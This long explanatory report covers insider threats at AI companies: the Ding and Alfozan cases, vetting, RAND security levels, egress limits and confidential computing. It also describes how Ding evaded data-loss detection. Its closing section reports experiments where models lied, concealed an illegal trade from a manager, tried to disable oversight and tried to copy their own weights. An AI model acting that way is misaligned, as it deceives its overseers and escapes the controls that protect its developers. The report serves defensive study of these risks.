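The two best-known insider cases at American AI companies do not involve stolen model weights. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied documents about the chips and computing clusters that run large models, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, of hiding a recorder in a conference room. He has pleaded not guilty. Both men had badges and logins, so the cases are about whether an employer can recognise a threat among its own staff.

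### What Linwei Ding took

Ding moved to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree, worked for several Silicon Valley companies and joined Google in 2019, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* He wrote software for the data centres where Google trains and runs large AI models, and his job gave him access to confidential documents about them.

On 21 May 2022 Ding began uploading these documents to a personal account on Google's cloud service, and he continued until 2 May 2023. Google had software that looks for confidential data leaving its network. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* alleges that Ding got past it by copying text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDF files and uploading those.

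The reported size of the theft grew during the case. Prosecutors cited more than 500 files when they first charged Ding in March 2024, and more than 1,000 in a new indictment in February 2025. At the trial they presented over 2,000 pages. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that they said 105 of the documents contained trade secrets. These files are tiny compared with a large model. If each were one megabyte, a thousand of them would make one gigabyte, about a thousandth of the size of Mistral's Large 4 at one byte per parameter. A traffic limit strict enough to delay a theft of weights for months might therefore have delayed Ding by less than a day.

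The documents covered most of what makes up an AI supercomputer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists Tensor Processing Units, Google's own AI chips, and Google's systems built from graphics processing units, the kind of chip most other AI companies use. It also lists the software that lets the chips communicate, the software that combines thousands of them into one machine, and a custom network card that moves data between them.

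This is the operating knowledge that is supposed to make stolen weights hard to use, but much of it is written down, and an insider can copy documents more easily than weights. Someone with both a Google model and Ding's documents would know far more about running the model at scale than someone with the model alone.

The documents would be less useful to a thief who wanted to run a single copy of a model than to someone who wanted to run thousands of agents or train new models. Anyone with a chip design would also still need a manufacturer able to make the chip.

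Documents also do not convey tacit knowledge, but Ding had worked on Google's systems for years. In a document for investors, the company he later founded in China cited its "experience" with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors argued that the material would let him skip much of the design work. They did not have to prove that he could have built such a platform, and a pitch to investors is weak evidence that he could.

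### How Google found out

On 13 June 2022, three weeks after the first upload, Ding received emails about a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. In late October he went to China, where he stayed for almost five months and met investors. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own AI company, and in November he presented it at an investors' conference in Beijing. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either company, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

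In December 2023, while Ding was in China, an intern used Ding's badge to enter a Google building to make it look as if Ding was at work. That month, less than two weeks before he resigned, Ding downloaded the documents from his cloud account to his own computer.

Google eventually noticed unusual activity and reported it to the authorities, prosecutors said at the trial. McConnell (2026), in *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat*, a commentary from the law firm BakerHostetler, treats this as an example for other companies to follow. But Ding kept his job for about 19 months after the first upload and left by resigning, which suggests that Google learned what he had done very late, by which time the documents could have reached anyone.

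A check at hiring would almost certainly have missed him. When Google hired him in 2019, he was a well-qualified engineer who had lived in the United States for nine years, and as far as anyone has shown, he took nothing until 2022. Even the job offer from China seems to have come after the first upload.

Checks during Ding's employment could have found much more. He had a second job, spent months abroad with investors and appeared at a conference under his own company's name. McConnell recommends that employers combine technical warnings, such as uploads to personal accounts, with signs like undisclosed businesses and unexplained travel. Neither kind of evidence against Ding was conclusive, but together they should have led somebody to question him. The intern might also have reported him. It is unclear how much the intern knew, but at Malmstrom, too, the colleagues of people who broke the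 rules helped them or kept quiet.

### A sentence of less than a year

On 29 January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. He ruled that prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended, while taking the files, that China's government would benefit. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent-recruitment programme only in late 2023, months after the last upload.

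Ding's convictions for stealing trade secrets stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervision, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000. Chhabria thought the usual range for the offence, zero to six months, was too lenient. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

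That penalty is mild compared with the 40 years Joshua Schulte received for leaking the CIA's hacking tools. It is also shorter than the 18 months Anthony Levandowski received for taking secrets about self-driving cars from Google, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Ding allegedly owned a fifth of the first Chinese company's stock, so an engineer in his position might think the possible gain was worth a year in prison.

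The US government has since also put pressure on possible users of the documents. In October 2026, more than four years after the first upload, it sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

### The recorder at OpenAI

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI in July 2025 after working at Meta. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port behind a television in a conference room that executives used. Agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with one offence, using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison.

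The room had no camera when someone placed the recorder there, about two days before it was found. But other cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room, which he had no authority to use, nearly a dozen times in September, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). OpenAI then added a camera, which filmed him on 5 October as he entered and looked behind the television. OpenAI said it had also used its own AI models to identify the device and where it had come from.

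Prosecutors say that AI helped Alfozan too. In the days before the recorder was installed, someone used his wife's chatbot account to ask how to build a recorder that runs continuously and encrypts what it stores. At work, he allegedly used a staff AI tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and executives' calendars. He also allegedly asked it for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and about who was likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers.

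The tool let him search faster, without needing to know where to look or to ask colleagues who might have wondered why he wanted to know. It also left a record of his questions, which is now part of the evidence against him. A company that reviewed such questions as they came in might have noticed sooner that an engineer was studying other people's meetings.

Prosecutors later described a much larger collection of recordings. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which summarises the Financial Times, reports that he had over 160 hours of audio and had recorded dozens of meetings in three weeks of September. If so, he had been recording for weeks before he installed the device that OpenAI found in an apparently routine search. Prosecutors also say that he used AI to transcribe the recordings, named the files by their content and uploaded some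 of them to Dropbox, according to UA.News' *Прокурори США пов’язують ексспівробітника OpenAI з владою Саудівської Аравії*. One person would need a month of full-time work to listen to 160 hours of meetings, but software can transcribe them much faster.

His lawyers call the allegations "wholly out of character" and describe him as a tinkerer whose curiosity went too far. They point out that the government has not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign state. Prosecutors have emphasized his contacts. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly urged him over WhatsApp to join an AI project in the kingdom, and he agreed but wanted to wait until his OpenAI stock vested. When agents arrested him, he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for a flight three days later. His lawyers replied that he also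 had an American citizenship interview on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.

The suspicion of espionage has weakened since the arrest. In November prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November a prosecutor said that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer, but having it does not prove that he stole it. Judge Alex Tse ordered his release that day on a $1 million bond, with a curfew and an ankle monitor, and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now". Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that the trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, but his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

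### Could OpenAI have known?

Even if the allegations are true, a check for debt, which can reveal people who are open to bribery, would probably have found nothing, because OpenAI paid Alfozan $385,000 a year and gave him $2.2 million in stock when he joined. A check of his work history would not have raised much concern either, since Meta had already employed him.

A check of his foreign contacts might have found his relationship with the Saudi royal. Prosecutors say the two were in frequent touch throughout 2025 and 2026, so the contact may have begun before OpenAI hired him. But he made no secret of his ties to the kingdom. The Saudi press had praised him as a pioneer, and in September 2026 he hosted a discussion that the Saudi communications minister attended. OpenAI was also meeting Saudi officials, and could reasonably have seen his connections as useful. The contacts might have justified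 withholding information about those meetings from him, but would hardly have justified refusing to hire him.

Locking the conference room door would have helped more than any background check. OpenAI says it has no sign that the man in this case improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data. A recorder cannot capture weights, but it can record a researcher explaining a training method, which is the kind of secret Miles Brundage expects to leak anyway.

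### OpenAI's shared code store

OpenAI employees had complained about its internal security for years. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters that some had raised concerns with its leaders and board even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and had concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. The Reuters article, which The Indian Express republished, reports that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, or monorepo, so anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work.

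The store was so large and confusing that it may have put off some attackers, which made it an accidental form of operational complexity. An intruder who got in might need weeks to find anything useful, and a longer search increased the risk of discovery. AI agents can now read through that much code quickly. The same change affects any secret protected mainly by the patience needed to find it.

In July 2026, researchers from the security company Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. From there they reached some internal systems, including the monorepo. They told OpenAI, which said it had made similar attacks harder. The attack showed that outsiders could reach the monorepo with AI's help, but not how much an agent could have learned from it.

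OpenAI replied that the monorepo does not contain all of its code or the critical details of its models, including their weights, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. If so, someone who copied the whole monorepo would still not have a model to run. But the code could help a thief who got the weights some other way, particularly if it included the software that OpenAI uses to run its models. OpenAI's answer makes that less likely, but outsiders cannot check it.

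Reuters found signs that OpenAI is now giving security more weight. In August the executive running an internal security project moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto it, according to one source. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, doubts that AI companies will go far enough. He wrote that their leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense.

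### What the companies do now

Companies say little about how they check applicants, and much of what the public knows comes from anonymous employees or the companies' own statements. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation covering OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The table combines this summary with accounts of training and monitoring from the Wall Street Journal and the court cases.

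| Company | Checking and watching staff | Offices and access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hires from the CIA; an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years runs corporate security; training about spies | Turnstiles and "tented spaces"; separate areas for public and private meetings; separate stores for sensitive code |
| Anthropic | "Strict" vetting and monitoring for insider risks, by its own account; former intelligence staff in "internal risk" jobs | Access controls, without public details |
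| Google | Software that looks for confidential data leaving the network; training about spies | Badges for entering buildings |
| Meta | Few public details | A closed building for its Superintelligence Lab, where even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit |

Background checks are the least visible part of staff screening. Anthropic says publicly that its vetting is strict but not what it looks for, and even less is known about the checks at Google and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic have also brought in people who know how governments approach the problem. A retired general who once ran the National Security Agency sits on OpenAI's board, and a former deputy director of the CIA advises Anthropic. They may know how foreign intelligence services recruit, but their former agencies had legal powers that an AI company lacks.

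One scenario in OpenAI's staff training, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint, involves a stranger who brings a child to a playground, befriends an employee and asks about work. The company also warns staff about seduction and tells them to wipe whiteboards, in case somebody has recruited the cleaners, and not to wear its logo outside the office. This kind of training helps honest employees avoid giving something away by accident. It does little about an employee who wants to take something, except perhaps by teaching colleagues what to look for.

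Screening at hiring should work best against applicants who lie about who they are, because the lie already exists when the employer checks. In the filing for its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. This is stronger evidence than a warning that it could happen, since companies going public list nearly every risk their lawyers can think of. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that the risks took up almost a third of Anthropic's filing.

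Anthropic also warned that outsiders could pressure its existing staff. Aviv Nahum, who runs a company that sells software for detecting insiders, told the Wall Street Journal that employers traditionally confirm who someone is and then trust what they do, which misses dangers that develop over time. Ding's case supports this claim, although Nahum has a commercial interest in making it.

Employees who change jobs are a more ordinary problem. OpenAI and Apple have been in court over claims that departing staff took confidential files to their new employer, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued an engineer who went to OpenAI. A rival firm may therefore not need a spy, since it can offer someone a better job, and the new employee would keep their skills whatever a court ruled about the files.

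### The dispute over foreign staff

Several Trump administration officials regard Chinese nationals at American AI companies as a security vulnerability and allege that some pass secrets to Beijing. Some people inside the companies have had similar worries. One of them was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was a researcher at OpenAI in 2023. He feared that China could infiltrate the company, and that year he set out his concerns for colleagues in a memo called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab".

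The US government briefly came close to keeping foreign staff away from the best models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and its foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June. Khawam and Schnabel, who describe the episode in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, warn that the government could impose the same restriction on any company's future models.

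They oppose a ban because the companies depend on foreign researchers. They cite an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Of the researchers who published at top AI conferences in 2024, 38 per cent had earned their first degree in China. China tries to recruit them, so excluding them could give it the expertise the policy was meant to protect. Simon (2026), in a policy brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank, makes the same argument about American research in general and calls exclusion by nationality "strategic self-harm".

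Ding and Alfozan are both foreign nationals, but this is weak evidence that foreign staff are more dangerous. If 70 per cent of a workforce came from abroad and nationality made no difference, two insiders picked at random would both be from abroad about half of the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Investigators may also look harder at foreign suspects. A ban on foreign staff would also have missed serious insiders in other fields, such as Schulte and the anthrax suspect Bruce Ivins, who were both Americans.

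A ban might not have applied to Ding. He became a lawful permanent resident in 2021, a year before the thefts, and American export rules do not count permanent residents as foreign persons.

The officials still have some reason to worry, because a government can threaten relatives who live under its control, and an employee who does not want to help might give in. Even someone with a spotless record can be at risk. The risk depends on where a person's family lives, and citizenship is a poor guide to that, since many naturalised Americans have parents abroad and some foreign citizens have no close family in the country that issued their passport.

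### Vetting by risk

Khawam and Schnabel propose basing checks on how much harm a person could do. For most employees, a company would check only their immigration status and government lists of restricted people. It would look more closely at the foreign contacts of those who use unreleased models or test models for dangerous biological or hacking abilities. The few who could move the weights or switch off a model's safeguards would answer detailed questions about foreign influence and money, and the checks would continue for as long as they had access.

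The idea comes from companies that handle military technology. Under one American rule on arms exports, nationality alone does not bar someone from such technology, and in some cases employers can look instead at "substantive contacts". These include regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents and business ties there. Ding's months in China and his Chinese companies would have counted as substantive contacts if somebody had applied this test after 2022. Alfozan's conversations with a Saudi royal might also have counted if the rule covered Saudi Arabia.

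The same test would also flag many innocent people. A researcher who visits her parents in Shanghai every summer would be flagged for regular travel, and one who still writes papers with his old professor would be flagged for continuing contact. Someone would have to decide which ties matter, and researchers would notice if Chinese colleagues always got the longest interviews. Still, unlike a ban based on citizenship, a review of contacts lets employees explain them.

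Deciding which staff are high-risk is hard. Khawam and Schnabel reserve the strictest checks for people who can move weights or disable safeguards, and Ding is not known to have done either. He took the knowledge needed to run models at scale. A company that graded jobs only by access to the weights might have put him in a lower-risk group. Alfozan allegedly recorded conversations in a room he had no permission to enter, so a company that looked only at his official access would have underestimated what he could reach.

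Some foreign employees would face limits even if they passed vetting. If their work exposes them to controlled technology, the company may need a separate licence for each person and must keep them away from that work while it waits. As a matter of policy, the government refuses licences for Chinese citizens to access military technical data. Khawam and Schnabel think companies will probably have to exclude these employees from tests designed to draw out information about weapons, but not from advanced models in general.

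### What a company may check

An employer can confirm an applicant's identity, degrees and past jobs, search public records and ask for references. It can also monitor what employees do on its computers and in its buildings. It usually cannot find out whether a foreign intelligence service has approached them, because any record of this would be in secret government files. Federal law also bars most private employers from giving applicants lie detector tests, which the armed forces can require of some people who handle nuclear weapons.

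Most leading American AI companies have their headquarters in California, where state law further complicates screening. If an employer pays an outside firm to investigate someone's character or background, it must explain the inquiry in writing, get the person's written consent and let them ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. But the law doesn't forbid the inquiry, and it protects applicants from false reports they would otherwise never hear about.

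Discrimination law restricts what a company may do with the answers. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers from rejecting people because of their national origin, and immigration law forbids them from rejecting many permanent residents and refugees because of their citizenship. Both laws make exceptions for certain government requirements, such as those for jobs that need a security clearance. A company does not qualify for these exceptions by deciding that its models are important to national security.

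The government could do the part of staff screening that companies cannot. A June 2026 presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed help with vetting staff as one possible form of partnership. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the agencies could keep the secret information and give the company only a recommendation on whether someone should have access. Congress could also exempt a small number of sensitive AI jobs from the procedures in California's law.

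Government help would not make vetting reliable, since Schulte and Ivins both passed government checks. Agencies would help most when they already have relevant information about an applicant, such as a meeting with a foreign intelligence officer. They would have little to add about an engineer like Ding, who had apparently done nothing wrong by the time Google hired him.

A secret recommendation could also ruin a career by mistake. If an AI researcher lost access because of a file that neither she nor her employer could read, she would have trouble rebutting it unless a more senior official who could read it had to review the decision, as in the American nuclear forces.

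## RAND's security levels: fewer people with access and limits on copying

Better vetting would still leave some malicious employees undetected. A company can limit the damage by giving fewer people access to the weights and by making the file harder to copy. Most discussion of these measures starts from a 2024 RAND study that describes 38 ways to steal weights. The study divides attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states, and sets a security level for each, from SL1 to SL5.

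### Five levels for five classes of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies. Experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each attack method. RAND then placed each defence at the lowest security level meant to stop attackers who could plausibly use the method it guards against. Eight of the methods are probably beyond criminals and insiders but within reach of leading states, so a company needs defences against these methods only at SL4 and SL5.

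| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main demands on staff | Main demands on machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security training for new employees | Access controls, a log of who used what, more than a password to log in |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Regular training; fake phishing emails to find careless staff | Encrypted weights, on servers only; a log of every sensitive action |
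| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Background checks for everyone; extensive screening every six months for people with access to the weights | A few central copies; software that lets staff use the weights without reading them; alarms for unusual traffic |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states | Occasional tests of employees' integrity; vetting of investors | Hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing; no phones or laptops near the weights |
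| SL5 | A leading state's highest-priority operations | Supervision of everyone who enters; protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material | A completely isolated network, except for the copies that serve customers |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The number of independent layers of defence also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent only if the security team believes it would hold after all the others had failed.

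RAND offers these lists as a starting point, not as a standard for companies to pass. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top state's most important operations. A company that reaches SL4 has therefore taken measures that informed people considered reasonable, but nobody has shown that they would keep a state out. In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

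SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. At SL3 the company trains staff to report suspicious behaviour and tells them that it monitors every use of the weights. RAND cites a Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases. Encouraging colleagues to speak up could help in these cases, though in the rest, apparently, nobody had noticed anything to report.

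An SL3 company also hires an outside team, gives it an employee's login and asks it to try to reach the weights. The test shows how much a malicious employee could do, even if the company doesn't know whether it has one.

### Fewer people to check

Few employees need the weights file itself. RAND suggests that at SL3, at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights, with strict limits on the output. At most 50 should have direct access, on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to make copies. Copying the full weights, such as for a new data centre, would also need approval from several people, including a senior executive.

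To see why these caps matter, suppose that 2,000 people have access to the weights and two of them are malicious. A background check catches 70 per cent of malicious people and wrongly flags 3 per cent of everyone else. These rates are assumptions, because nobody knows the real ones. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on personnel security and AI, describes personnel security as an immature discipline with little evidence for many of its established practices.

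On average, the check flags about 60 innocent people and 1.4 malicious ones, and misses another 0.6 malicious people. Only about one in 44 flagged people is malicious, so dismissing everyone flagged would be unjust and investigating them all would be expensive. The table compares these results with those for a company that gives only 50 people access, assuming the same share of them, one in a thousand, is malicious.

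| Average number of people | 2,000 with access | 50 with access |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious before the check | 2 | 0.05 |
| Malicious and caught | 1.4 | 0.035 |
| Malicious and missed | 0.6 | 0.015 |
| Innocent but flagged | 60 | 1.5 |

To match that result with 2,000 people, screening would have to catch more than 99 per cent of the malicious ones. Nothing in the record of the American nuclear forces or the CIA suggests that screening can be that good. The cap is also fairer to innocent employees, because a company with only one or two false alarms can investigate each one properly.

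Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Better software can narrow this disagreement, because a researcher who can run experiments through a restricted interface has less need to read the weights directly.

### When spies target the 50

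The calculation assumes that the 50 are no more likely to be malicious than other employees. A foreign intelligence service would try to change that by getting its own candidate into one of the 50 jobs or recruiting someone who already has one. If the 50 were ten times as likely to be malicious, the check would miss an average of 0.15 people, a quarter of the 0.6 it would miss among all 2,000 employees. If they were 40 times as likely, the company could expect two malicious people among the 50, as many as among the 2,000, and the cap would have no benefit.

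RAND thinks recruiting an insider is easier and less risky than many people assume, because recruiters can hide whom they work for. An employee who would never help a foreign government might help someone who claims to share their political ideals. Screening every six months might catch an employee recruited since the last check. It will help less against a trained agent, because whatever got the agent through the first check may also work on later ones.

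Still, a company can give each person much more attention when it has 50 to watch instead of 2,000. It can interview each of them at length, offer help to anyone in debt or under threat, and notice sooner when someone's behaviour changes. If this raised the share of malicious people it caught from 70 to 90 per cent, the company would miss only 0.2 people on average, even if two of the 50 were malicious.

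### What stricter vetting would cost

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have extended the scale to the secret methods that companies use to train models. They list 44 ways to obtain these methods. The experts they consulted thought that every class of attacker, even amateurs, could readily get them through people, partly because employees accidentally reveal details in conversation or at conferences. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means telling each person only what their work requires.

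At the top two levels, protecting a company's methods would change how researchers live and work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list vetting to government standards, shielded buildings, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. They expect this to reduce productivity more than protecting weights would, because researchers discuss methods in their everyday work, whereas weights are a file the company can lock up. A company might therefore reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only SL2 for its methods.

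Lisa Thiergart doubts that AI companies could simply adopt the government's system. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people across the industry who want to make SL5 possible within three years. In *Security*, a talk given in May 2025, Thiergart (2025) argued that American security clearances take too long, that strict compartmentalisation would slow research too much, and that the companies could not replace their many foreign engineers. She wants to adapt what governments already do and invent new methods where that fails.

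In *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda for the whole field published in July 2026, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues also call for vetting designed for people with access to sensitive AI. They asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to rank possible projects. Vetting was not among the ten ranked most important, though sharing information about threats came second and partnerships between governments and companies came sixth. Some of the researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing. They disclose that it could profit from several of the recommendations, but do not list vetting as one of them.

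### A limit on how fast data can leave

A warhead or an aircraft is hard to steal partly because it is big and heavy. A company can make a file similarly hard to steal with an egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave the protected network. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text, points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network, however clever the attack.

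The table shows the effect on a file of 1.05 terabytes, the size of Mistral's Large 4 at one byte per parameter. The third column is for a thief who needs only a tenth of the data. RAND advises companies to plan for this because a compressed or partial copy may still be dangerous. The last column gives the number of customers who could receive text at the same time if each gets ten tokens a second and each token takes four bytes.

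| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 1.05 TB | Time to copy a tenth of it | Customers served at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 14 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 31 million |
| 10 megabits a second | 10 days | 1 day | 31,000 |
| 1 megabit a second | 97 days | 10 days | 3,100 |
| 13 kilobits a second | 20 years | 2 years | 40 |

The strictest limit in the table lets out 5 per cent of the file a year, the figure RAND suggests for SL4. A limit of 10 megabits a second is useful only if somebody notices the theft within days. The CIA took ten and a half months to find out that Joshua Schulte had copied its hacking tools. In that time, a thief could have copied the whole file three times even at 1 megabit a second.

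The last column helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about these limits. Some called them an extremely useful defence that would hardly inconvenience legitimate users, while others said they would not work and would do severe harm. A limit of 13 kilobits a second may be enough for a model that only a few researchers use, but a popular chatbot could not operate under it, and images and video need far more capacity than text. A developer could spread its customers over several data centres, each with its own limit, but would then have more copies of the weights to guard.

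Text can be compressed much more than weights can, so a company that compressed its model's answers could set a lower limit without serving fewer people. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also outlines a system in which a weaker model writes all the text customers see and sends questions to the most capable model, which may return only a few bits at a time. Customers would get some of the stronger model's ability, and very little data would leave the most closely guarded machines.

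*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends enforcing the egress limit in hardware, so that it holds even if nobody detects the theft. Administrators can change limits set in software, and Schulte had been an administrator. The standard acknowledges that the method works only when the model is much larger than the output people need from it. If small models became dangerous, a company would need other protection. An egress limit also doesn't stop somebody from carrying a drive out of the building, which is one reason for RAND's ban on devices near the weights.

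RAND suggests limiting each of the company's own researchers to about 1 gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, one researcher would need almost 88 years to steal the 1.05-terabyte file, and 50 conspiring researchers would need 21 months. But much of the popular software for finding faults in models and studying how they work gives its users the full weights, which would break RAND's rules. Researchers could use it in a sealed room on a computer with no outside connections, but RAND expects this to be expensive and hard to provide for many people.

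Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer that limits outgoing data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) names it as a user of the method. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after April 2026, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report confirms this but describes limits in the network, not in the hardware as SL4 requires. According to the same essay, there is some evidence that OpenAI may be doing something similar, though OpenAI has published less detail. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that other software reach the weights only through a narrow interface with defences against copying, but it does not establish that Google does this.

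### Weights that work only on approved machines

Confidential computing could make stolen weights unusable without a key, much as a permissive action link prevents a thief from arming a stolen warhead without the right code. In the version that RAND describes, a protected area inside the chip creates a key that never leaves it, and the weights stay encrypted everywhere else. The chip decrypts them only for software that the company has checked and signed, and that software can send out the model's answers but not the weights or the key.

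RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use on AI chips. The versions available for those chips also did not protect against someone with physical access to the machine. Two years later, the experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the projects they considered, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Neither was among the six they thought most cost-effective. They probably would not have ranked confidential computing so high if the leading companies had already finished the work.

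Confidential computing protects against copying, but a criminal who takes over a customer's account can still query the model, because the approved machine processes the queries as usual. The company also has to trust the chip's maker and the employees who approve the software. Those employees are in a similar position to the people who look after nuclear weapons codes, so the company would need to screen them just as carefully.

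Researchers with new ideas for studying the weights would have to wait for the company to check and sign their code before trying them. At SL5, RAND also rules out any backup method for recovering a key, since a thief might use it too. A company that lost a key could therefore lose that copy of the model.

### Where the companies stand

Companies do not publish their security levels, so outsiders have to estimate them. In May 2025 Thiergart thought that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have begun parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* described frontier developers' security as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. Each estimate is one person's judgement and does not rest on a published audit. If the later estimate is right, these companies can probably stop most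 criminals and insiders but not the standard operations of a leading state.

Some of Anthropic's defences go beyond SL3. Besides limiting outgoing data, it allows only approved programs to run, which is an SL4 measure. But its security record in early 2026 was poor. In March it accidentally revealed information about Mythos Preview, then an unreleased model, and later that month it exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, unauthorised people reportedly used a contractor's access to get into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic began giving it to selected partners. They could use the model, which is much less serious than having its weights. Still, a company that makes such mistakes may be less secure than its list of defences suggests.

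The weights most worth stealing may belong to models the public has never seen. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Companies also keep research versions that lack the usual safeguards, which a thief would otherwise have to remove. *Closing the AI Security Gap* therefore proposes raising security for the riskiest internal models first, to about SL4. This would cost less than protecting every model at once, and a company could learn how much inconvenience its staff will accept.

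New laws may make the estimates more reliable. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) explains that California and New York require frontier developers to report on the risks of using their models internally, but set no minimum standard of protection. Delaney and colleagues want companies to tell regulators how many people have each kind of access, how they vet them and how often staff break security rules. They recommend keeping this information confidential because it could help a malicious insider, so regulators could compare companies but the public would still depend on estimates.

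### AI agents with employees' access

AI agents increasingly do employees' work and need some of the same access. Delaney and colleagues expect agents that automate AI research to need broad access to a company's code, training systems and computers. A company would gain little from cutting human access to the weights to 50 people if it gave thousands of agents the same access.

Martin and Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and they argue that the definition applies equally well to an AI system. They cite an experiment in which a model playing a stock trader received an illegal tip, used it, and hid the reason from its manager. They do not think this proves that the model meant to deceive anyone, since the wording of its instructions could explain what it did. But a company that loses its weights suffers the same harm whatever the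 agent intended. An outsider might also manipulate an agent that previously worked properly. In 2025, Martin and Mercer found that most personnel security specialists were not thinking about AI, nor were most AI experts considering insiders.

In a June 2026 memo, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues found the same gap in the US government's rules. Most of its insider-threat programmes refer to a "person" or "personnel", so they may not cover AI models. Yet the US military's AI platform already has over 1.3 million users, and models run on some of its classified networks. By contrast, Delaney and colleagues note that companies that sign Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI developers must protect against insider threats, including models that try to copy themselves out or commit sabotage.

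In the memo, Pistillo and colleagues recommend treating models much as the government treats people with security clearances. An agency would test a model before giving it access, monitor it continuously, and withdraw its access if it did something on a list of disqualifying acts. In experiments, models have lied, tried to switch off oversight and tried to copy their own weights, though Pistillo and colleagues admit that a model may never do this in ordinary use. Most of them work for Apollo Research, which tests models for this kind of behaviour and could gain work if agencies followed the advice.

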